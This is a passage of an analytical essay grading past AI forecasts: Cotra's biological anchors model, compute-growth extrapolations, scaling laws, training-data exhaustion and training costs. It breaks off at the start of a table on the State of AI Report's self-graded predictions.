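In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar list three corrections she made to the price of computation. Her reference chip was out of date, and its successor was two to three times as powerful. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had used. And developers were using about half of their chips' theoretical speed, up from a third. Together these corrections mean that a dollar buys 6 to 13.5 times as much computation. With effective compute growing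 about 2.5-fold a year, as her inputs implied, that brings the date forward by only two or three years. Most of the ten-year shift came from her judgment of what would be needed, because she now thought that AI able to speed up AI research might be enough and that short training horizons were more plausible.

### Were the spending forecasts right?

Alexander revisited the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) and concluded that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong on algorithmic progress. It is not obvious why he judged her close on spending, since she had predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025 and GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of early 2025, reportedly cost about $400 million to train.

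Alexander compares yearly growth rates, and his figures for what happened match Epoch AI's breakdown of the largest training runs. Each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, the chips were 1.4 times as fast, and the runs lasted 1.5 times as long, which together made about 3.6 times as much computation. But Alexander appears to use 1.7 as the growth in willingness to spend, when it is the growth in the number of chips. A company that uses 1.7 times as many chips for 1.5 times as long pays for about 2.6 times as many chip-hours, so spending on each run grew considerably faster than 1.7 times a year.

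His conclusion still holds for the years up to 2025. Training costs had to grow 2.9-fold a year to rise from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $1 billion in five years, and they grew about 2.6-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5. Cotra's $1 billion figure was about two and a half times too high, after costs had risen nearly a hundredfold. The error may be even smaller, because she expected the developer of the most expensive model not to release it.

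Cotra also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Her 2022 figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Without the three corrections, it would have been roughly 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷. At that price, $1 billion buys 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest known training run by the end of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶. On this reconstruction, her forecast of training compute was almost exactly right, and much better than the forecast by the Metaculus professionals, who had two more years of data.

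| Input | Cotra's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run by 2025 | $1 billion | Too high, by about 2.5 times |
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | Roughly 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022 | Both too low |
| Compute of the largest run by 2025 | Roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About right |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | Too low; about 3-fold on the usual estimate |
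| Spending growth after 2025 | 1.4-fold a year | Too early to grade |

The last row matters because most of the growth in her model comes after 2025. She expected growth in spending to slow sharply, but there is little sign of that yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in total spending on computing at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, though these totals include the cost of running models for customers. Training runs have also been getting longer, which Cotra left out, but that can't continue for long. If chips and algorithms improve quickly enough, a developer gets a better result from a shorter run started later, and Epoch AI estimates that runs may stop getting longer around 2027.

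### Why a study of image classifiers misled her

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an improvement that one tournament team also extrapolated. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

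Cotra assumed slower progress than the study found, for two reasons. Large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow test such as image classification, but nobody could do that for a transformative model, since none existed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the eventual error, measured on a logarithmic scale. If she had used the study's rate, her estimate would still have been far below threefold.

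The study's main weakness as a guide was that it measured progress towards a fixed and fairly easy target. Alexander cites later research in which the measured rate of progress varied about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By the late 2010s, researchers had found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet, but they still had plenty of room to improve the best models.

Some improvements also help only large models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on faster chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the most important of DeepSeek's algorithmic changes work best at large scale. A test that trained small classifiers to a 2012 standard could hardly have detected such gains.

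Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

### How fast algorithms improve

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The figure includes only gains in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out gains from later stages, such as the training that produced reasoning models.

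The highest recent estimate is far above that, at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The estimate includes later training and covers 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that level and measures how quickly that amount fell.

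| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Time to halve the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Cotra | A transformative model, from 2025 | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 24 to 42 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3-fold | 8 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

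The last two rows measure different things. Once a company has shown that something is possible, others can often repeat it with much less compute, partly by training their models on the first model's answers. Cotra's model requires the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a new level for the first time. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* made a related objection, arguing that catching up with a model such as Llama is much easier than catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and that a single estimate describes neither case.

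Counting individual inventions suggests smaller gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that five common refinements to language models together cut the computing needed by a factor of less than 1.5. The post adds perhaps another factor of three for designs that use only part of the model for each word. Since these are total gains, these inventions can't explain much of a threefold gain every year. Better training data may explain some of it, since Ho and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of data and algorithms. Threefold remains a reasonable central estimate for Cotra's purposes, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

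### What a wrong growth rate does to the date

Alexander writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a successor to her model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it grew 10.7-fold. The middle of Cotra's range for transformative AI is roughly 10¹² times the effective compute of GPT-3, the largest model of 2020. If that much is needed, reaching it would take 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth (12 / log₁₀ 3.6) and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth (12 / log₁₀ 10.7).

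This example shows how sensitive the date is to the growth rate. It isn't the model's output, because Cotra used a range of requirements and expected growth to slow.

The figure of 3.6 is probably a slip, because Alexander uses the same number for the measured growth in physical compute. He took the comparison from a report card that he credits to John Crox, a 2025 analysis of Davidson's model. The report card lists expected growth of about 2.5-fold a year and actual growth of about 12-fold. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5 (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for price and about 1.32 for algorithms). At that rate, closing the same gap would take 30 years.

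The correction weakens Alexander's claim that fixing algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. Replacing a 1.3-fold gain with a threefold one cuts the wait to 13 years (from 21.6) if total growth starts at 3.6-fold, but to 16 years (from 30) if it starts at 2.5-fold. The estimate of algorithmic progress is still the largest error, but Cotra's assumption that spending would slow accounts for much of the rest.

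The date is just as sensitive to mistakes in the other direction. When the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the tournament superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model, the model's median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow so slowly.

### Davidson's successor model

Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published his model in 2023. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that he kept Cotra's method for estimating the compute requirement but added AI's effect on its own development. Once AI can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, both improve faster, which brings the next stage of automation sooner. Open Philanthropy describes this as improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm. According to Alexander, the feedback moved Cotra's median from 2053 to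 2043. The interactive version that Crox used gave about 2040.

Alexander says Crox put Epoch's growth rates into the model and got a date of 2030, but faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Because Davidson's model links the share of tasks automated to effective compute, this estimate cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

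Crox thought the right share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and it is very hard to measure. The growth rates come from data on models that companies have trained, but the lower requirement is a new judgment about how far AI still has to go. The 2030 date is therefore a new forecast, and it can't show that Cotra would have been right if she had known the growth rates.

### The critics

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the whole method was unsound. He saw no reason why the brain's computation should determine how much a machine needs. He also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, arguing that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He added that Cotra's date of 2050 fit "Platt's Law", a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy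 answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparisons with past forecasts did little to undermine the report, which he saw as one tool for thinking about dates.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date but wrong about the cause, because progress came from scaling up the existing paradigm. Critics of his retrospective replied that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement must therefore have come from sources other than added training compute, including the extra computation it does while answering.

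That objection has some force, because Cotra's model has no term for computation after training. But reasoning models are still large neural networks whose developers spend heavily on training, and long answers soon become expensive. Reasoning models therefore weaken the link between training compute and ability but don't remove it. Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date has held up well so far, but his prediction of a new paradigm is hard to grade because he didn't say how large a change would count.

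The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Since then, by Epoch AI's figures, faster chips have contributed only about a quarter of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale, and more chips and longer training runs have contributed the rest. Nostalgebraist was wrong about which input mattered most, but he also pointed out, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

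Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the most useful criticism. Writing two years after Cotra, he expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that her model was overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for inputs such as algorithmic progress. In the example above, a fixed gain of 1.3-fold gives one date, 21.6 years away. If gains of 1.3-fold, 2-fold and 3-fold are equally likely, the wait is 21.6, 16 or 13 years, so there is a one-in-three chance of closing the gap within about 13 years. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers current. Using ranges for the growth rates would have raised that chance.

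The dispute about method is over whether combining many rough guesses gives a useful answer. It often does when the guesses are independent and the errors small. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But errors in growth rates compound. Someone who assumes a gain of 1.3-fold a year when the true figure is threefold will be too low by a factor of about 4,000 after ten years. Cotra's critics are right that such an error can be hard to see in a long report, but her report listed the inputs separately, so others could find it.

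### The anchors and the date

We can't yet grade the anchors as we can the growth rates, except at the bottom of the range. Five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress multiplies the compute of 2025's largest known training run by 243, to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. Cotra's inputs implied roughly that level for 2030, so effective compute is about five years ahead of her forecast. That level is also more than ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and transformative AI hasn't arrived, so that anchor now looks too low.

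Alexander would also rule out the shortest horizons. He relies on estimates by METR, a research organisation, of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. He argues that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet hasn't transformed the world. But Cotra's horizon is the time needed to get feedback during training, which needn't match the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards. A model trained mostly on short exercises might still manage long projects.

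He also defends the stranger anchors by pointing out that the high and low ones cancel out, so the median barely changes if we keep only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. But this isn't evidence that the middle anchor is correct. The extremes also don't cancel out at early dates, since most of the model's 8% chance by 2030 came from the lifetime anchor.

It is too early to know whether the 2050 date is right. Alexander calls it about twenty years too late based on newer forecasts, but those disagree with each other. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, for example, gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor around the end of 2028 and that of her medium-horizon anchor in early 2031. AI progress in those years will be a much stronger test of the anchors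 than anything so far.

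## Extrapolations of training compute and model size

Cotra built her forecast of training compute from separate guesses about budgets and chip prices. A simpler method is to measure how fast compute has grown and assume it will continue at that rate. By early 2022, forecasters could choose between doubling times of 3.4 months, about six months and more than two years. Over the five years after GPT-3, doubling every 3.4 months would produce a training run about 36,000 times as large as doubling every two years.

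### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers well-known AI systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. It estimates training compute in two ways. If a paper described a model in enough detail, OpenAI counted the model's operations. For AlexNet, it multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 passes through the data, 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, two operations per step and a factor of three to include the backward pass, which comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their running time and their speed, which it assumed was about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five or six days, the second method gives almost the same result.

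AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 18 doublings in five years. The estimates for individual systems could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but errors of that size barely change the growth rate over such a large increase.

OpenAI expected cost to end the trend in training compute eventually, but warned against confidence that it would stop soon. The largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Since OpenAI gave neither a probability nor an end date, we can grade only other people's extrapolations of the trend.

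### The case against the trend

Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that such fast growth would soon become unaffordable. In January 2022, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave the fullest version of that argument.

Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of continuing the trend at the rates Google charged to rent its AI chips. The largest model would have cost more than $450 million at the end of 2021, about $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by June 2026.

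If training compute doubles every 3.4 months and the price of compute halves every two years, the cost of training still doubles about every four months. Lohn and Musser found that even this rapid fall in price would postpone the US-economy threshold only to May 2027. They also expected chip supply to limit growth. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and calculated that the model due at the end of 2025 would need every chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that limit by only a year. They also doubted that developers could split one model across many more chips, because the chips would spend too much time waiting for data from each other.

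They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have broken. But they also expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to concentrate on talent instead of outspending rivals. By 2025, the largest known training run had used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. Proving that a growth rate can't continue doesn't establish how much it will slow. One team in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made a similar mistake.

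Another critic, Lyzhov (2021), thought that growth had nearly stopped. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, whereas a doubling time of 3.4 months implied ten. Lohn and Musser, however, wrote that the same trend had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

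They disagree largely because of AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser's trend line, traced back to October 2017, gives about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 50 times less than AlphaGo Zero used. Training compute seems to have stagnated when GPT-3 is compared with that outlier, but GPT-3 is only about five times below the average line.

### A larger dataset

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with about 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. It found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that.

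Sevilla and colleagues also separated out a small group of unusually large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. They first chose these models by intuition and later justified the choice with a statistical threshold. The models' compute doubled only every 9.9 months, but the main analysis included just 16 of them, and the paper warns that the apparent slowdown could be noise.

A forecaster who wanted to predict the largest future models thus had a good reason to use the slower rate, since GPT-3 was one of the unusually large models. But an appendix to the same paper covered only models that had set a compute record, and it reported no slowdown after 2015. Someone who read only the main results could easily have used the wrong rate.

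### Sixty months after GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP to train, if we round its size to 175 billion parameters. If training compute doubled every *d* months from then on, it would reach 3.15 × 10²³ × 2^(60/*d*) FLOP in May 2025, 60 months later.

We can compare the results with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model whose training compute can be estimated from public information.

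| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | FLOP after 60 months | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI | 6.5 × 10²⁸ | 130 times too high |
| 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models since 2010 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | About right |
| 6 months | The same rate, rounded | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 times too low |
| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, unusually large models | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 24 times too low |
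| 24 months | Moore's Law, and the fastest growth compatible with Lyzhov's estimate | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 times too low |

Extrapolating from a six-month doubling time was very accurate. The remaining error is smaller than the effect of rounding 5.7 months up to six. The 9.9-month doubling time was too slow, even allowing for its stated uncertainty, since 7.7 months, the fast end of its range, still gives a figure about seven times too low. The Metaculus professionals' forecasts were too low because they used much the same rate.

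Starting the extrapolation from GPT-3 favors OpenAI's rate, because GPT-3 used less compute than the trend implied. Lohn and Musser calculated that the 3.4-month doubling trend implied about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest model of May 2020. Five more years of growth at that rate would have led to about 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 700 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

The extrapolation's accuracy also depends on the end date. As of September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Doubling every six months from GPT-3 implied about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, four times Grok 4's training compute. Either growth has slowed since mid-2025 or developers have trained larger models without publishing enough for outsiders to tell. Epoch AI still estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of fourfold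 (a six-month doubling) to sixfold.

### How much we know about closed models

Most leading companies no longer publish a model's size or the amount of text it trained on, so outsiders estimate compute indirectly. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost about $490 million. It based this on what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training since then. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are vague.

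Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of training. It had less information about GPT-4.5, so it inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. To do this, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches a closed model's score. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

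Estimates of this kind are based on the assumption that compute predicts ability, so they can't be used to test it. Figures such as the one for GPT-4.5 are useful for counting large models, but not as evidence that larger models score better.

These errors are too small to make the other growth rates right. For the 3.4-month doubling to be right, Grok 4 would have had to use 130 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, which would have cost about $64 billion. For the 9.9-month doubling to be right, the estimate would have to be 24 times too high. Sevilla co-founded Epoch AI, so largely the same group supplied the trend and the data for grading it. But only a very large bias would change the result, and anyone can check Epoch AI's calculations.

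### Why forecasts of model size failed

Forecasts of model size went wrong for a different reason. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's error falls as the model grows. They measured error as loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-seven chance has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

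Kaplan and colleagues found that, with plenty of training text, the loss of a model with *N* parameters is about (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076. They found a similar formula for compute, in which ten times as much compute, used well, lowers the loss by about 11%. The best model size for a given amount of compute grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, so ten times as much compute called for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. A forecaster who believed these results and expected compute to keep rising had to expect enormous models.

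Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's equations to estimate that training GPT-4 would take about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million. GPT-4 hadn't yet appeared, so they defined it as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters.

Two months after their report came out, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that includes both the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

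loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. For GPT-3, the second term, which depends on model size, is 0.06, and the third, which depends on the amount of training text, is 0.25. Most of the avoidable loss therefore came from too little text, and a larger model could have reduced the loss by at most 0.06. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which was smaller but was trained on more text.

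Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. They blamed part of the disagreement on how Kaplan's group had set the learning rate, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be. A common rule of thumb based on their results is 20 tokens per parameter, or *D* = 20*N*. Training compute is about 6*ND*, which then equals 120*N*², so the best model size for a budget of *C* FLOP is about √(*C*/120) parameters.

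Under the new rule, the best model for the 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Lohn and Musser's example has about 570 billion parameters, 31 times fewer than they assumed. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and took almost the same amount of compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. It has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about 120 times as much compute. A 17.5-trillion-parameter model trained by the same rule would have needed 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, far more than any known run.

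Lohn and Musser's compute figure for GPT-4 was less than twice Epoch AI's later estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues had changed how developers should use a given amount of compute, but did not address how much they would buy. If anything, their formula gave companies another reason to keep buying, since it showed how to get more out of each operation.

Trends in parameter counts were also much less steady than trends in compute. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of theirs in which model size in general had been doubling every 18 to 24 months, but language model size had been doubling every four to eight months after a jump between 2016 and 2018. Starting from GPT-3, 60 months of growth at the general rate gives 1 to 1.8 trillion parameters, while the slowest language model rate, doubling every eight months, gives 32 trillion.

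We can't grade those figures precisely because the developers of the largest closed models keep their sizes secret. Parameter counts have also become ambiguous, since many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Lohn and Musser mention that Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had already built such models with more than a trillion parameters. Only the parameters in use count towards the compute formula, so a model can have a huge total number of parameters and still take fairly little compute to train.

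### From loss to ability

Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but people mostly want to know what it will be able to do. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast this from the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper. He related the scores to each model's loss and used Kaplan's formulas to extend the curves to larger models. He estimated that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, and said he would be somewhat surprised if 100 times as much was enough.

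GPT-4 allows a partial check of Finnveden's extrapolations, since Epoch AI estimates that it took about 67 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, up from GPT-3's 79.3% and almost equal to the human score of 95.6%. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun or a blank refers to, the score rose from 77.7% to 87.5%, still below the human score of 94%. Finnveden was therefore too cautious about HellaSwag and may have been right about WinoGrande. But GPT-4 also benefited from better data and algorithms, which his curves held constant, so the HellaSwag result doesn't refute his claim about scaling alone.

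His approach works best on tests where small models already do better than chance. On MMLU, the smaller GPT-3 models' loss improved steadily with size while their scores stayed at the level of guessing, so the curve did not predict the largest model's jump in score. The Hendrycks group's extrapolation on MATH was much further off, since Minerva passed 40% with only 540 billion parameters, after extra training on mathematical text.

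OpenAI ran a stricter test while developing GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much compute. It also predicted the share of a set of programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. But larger models had been doing worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. Loss is thus predictable over a very wide range of compute, but abilities are predictable only on some tasks, and it's hard to know beforehand which ones.

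### Running out of text

If data must grow as fast as model size, developers may run out of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that language models would exhaust the supply of high-quality text, probably before 2026 and almost certainly before 2027 if trends continued. It counted text as high-quality if it had passed some kind of filter, as had books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, and web pages that many readers had recommended.

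The date comes from comparing the supply of text with the growth of training datasets. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, and expected it to grow by 4–5% a year. The largest training dataset had 2 trillion words, and datasets had been doubling about every 16 months. At that rate, the largest dataset would reach 9 trillion words after just over two doublings, which take about 34 months. Counting from October 2022, that gives August 2025. The researchers combined this method with a second one, which used the Chinchilla rule to estimate from projected compute how much text developers would want.

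"Will We Run Out of Data?" (2022) was right about the demand for training data. Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words at the usual rate of 0.8 words per token. That is more than the paper's central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence.

In the first version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues underestimated the supply of training text. Their 2024 update raised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date when models would use it all from 2024 to 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, which made the supply of good text about five times as large. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which multiplied the effective supply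 by another two to five.

Because datasets grow exponentially, such a large error in the estimated supply moved the date by only four years. For the same reason, finding more text wouldn't delay the date by much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding social media posts and private messages would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens and delay the date by roughly a year and a half, even if companies could get legal access to all of it. Developers can make models cheaper to run by training smaller ones on more text, but this would bring the date forward. If they trained on five times as many tokens per parameter as were used for Chinchilla, the text would run out in 2027.

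The 2022 forecast was therefore wrong about when usable text would run out. The paper had listed better filtering of ordinary web text and synthetic data (text generated by models) among the things that could prove it wrong. It said only that progress "might slow down" if nobody found new data or used data more efficiently. People who quoted the date without those conditions turned a reasonable warning into a false prediction. The revised forecast cannot be judged yet because most of its range lies ahead.

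### What training compute measures now

In 2020, nearly all of a language model's training compute went into pre-training, and the model used little computation to answer a question. A forecast of training compute was therefore a rough forecast of all the computation behind the model's answers.

Reasoning models need much more computation after pre-training. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates. A model of Llama 3.1's size would use about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer and 1.6 × 10¹⁶, or 40 times as much, if it reasoned for 20,000 tokens first. This computation doesn't count as training compute, but it may raise the model's benchmark scores considerably, so Epoch AI doesn't use such scores to estimate the training compute of o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

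Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts takes compute that the formula 6*ND* leaves out, and companies seldom disclose how much. A large share of Grok 4's compute may therefore have gone into a kind of training that GPT-3 didn't have. But even if half of it did, Grok 4's pre-training would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly below the forecast based on a six-month doubling time.

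Companies can now also improve their models without a record-size pre-training run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but it used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Companies were instead spending much of their compute on experiments with training methods. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any model before it, yet by Transformer's account it wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so even an exact forecast of the size of 2025's largest training run wouldn't have shown which model was best.

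## Predictions about spending, chips and electricity

Developers needed far more money, chips and electricity to increase training compute about 1,600-fold between 2020 and 2025. People had forecast all three, though most of those who predicted chip supply were thinking about chips for cars and laptops.

### What the largest training runs cost

The estimated cost of a training run depends on how the hardware is counted. A developer that buys chips can use them again, so Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, counted only the value that the hardware lost during each run. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year, as better ones come out. By their formula, a new $30,000 chip used in a three-month run adds about $2,400 to the cost. With servers, networking and electricity included, this method gives $40 million for GPT-4.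 Buying all the hardware used to train GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on the hardware's lost value.

| Model | Year | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 2023 | $30 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | About $400 million |
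| Grok 4 | 2025 | $490 million |

These estimates don't all use the same method, but the method makes little difference for Grok 4. Epoch AI got $490 million whether it used rental prices or the hardware's loss of value.

The result for 2025 was about half the $1 billion that Cotra forecast. The tournament superforecasters predicted $35 million for 2024, but by the end of that year the trend that Cottier and colleagues measured (2.4-fold growth a year) implied a training run costing nearly $200 million. Their forecast still looks better than it did in July 2023, since it nearly matches the $40 million estimate for GPT-4.

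Cottier and colleagues projected from the same trend that a single training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said developers would probably spend close to that on a single run in 2024. No run with a public estimate has cost that much. As of July 2026, the most expensive of these had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data.

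### The boom in capital expenditure

Even an exact forecast of the largest training run would have given little idea of companies' total spending. The International Energy Agency's 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the largest technology companies' capital expenditure at more than $400 billion in 2025. The agency expects it to rise a further 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Five companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

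Training Grok 4 cost about a thousandth of the 2025 total. Companies also need hardware for experiments, for running models for customers, and for services unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Metaculus question on AI investment didn't cover such spending, so it can't show whether anyone foresaw the boom.

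Chipmakers' investment plans are a better test, because a company that expects a boom has good reason to build for it. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, the industry was preparing for a slump. Fortune (2022) reported that SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, was considering cutting its 2023 capital expenditure by 25% because it was worried about demand for consumer electronics. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, warned that customers might use up their stocks before ordering more. It also cut its planned capital expenditure for 2022 from $44 billion to $40 billion, but this is weak evidence of the demand it expected, because it was also moving the delivery of some chipmaking equipment to 2023. Nothing in either company's reported plans suggests that it foresaw a boom in AI chips. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion.

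### A report that grades itself

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and business, includes predictions about funding and chip companies. Each edition makes up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The report gives these totals for its 2020 to 2022 editions.

| Edition | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
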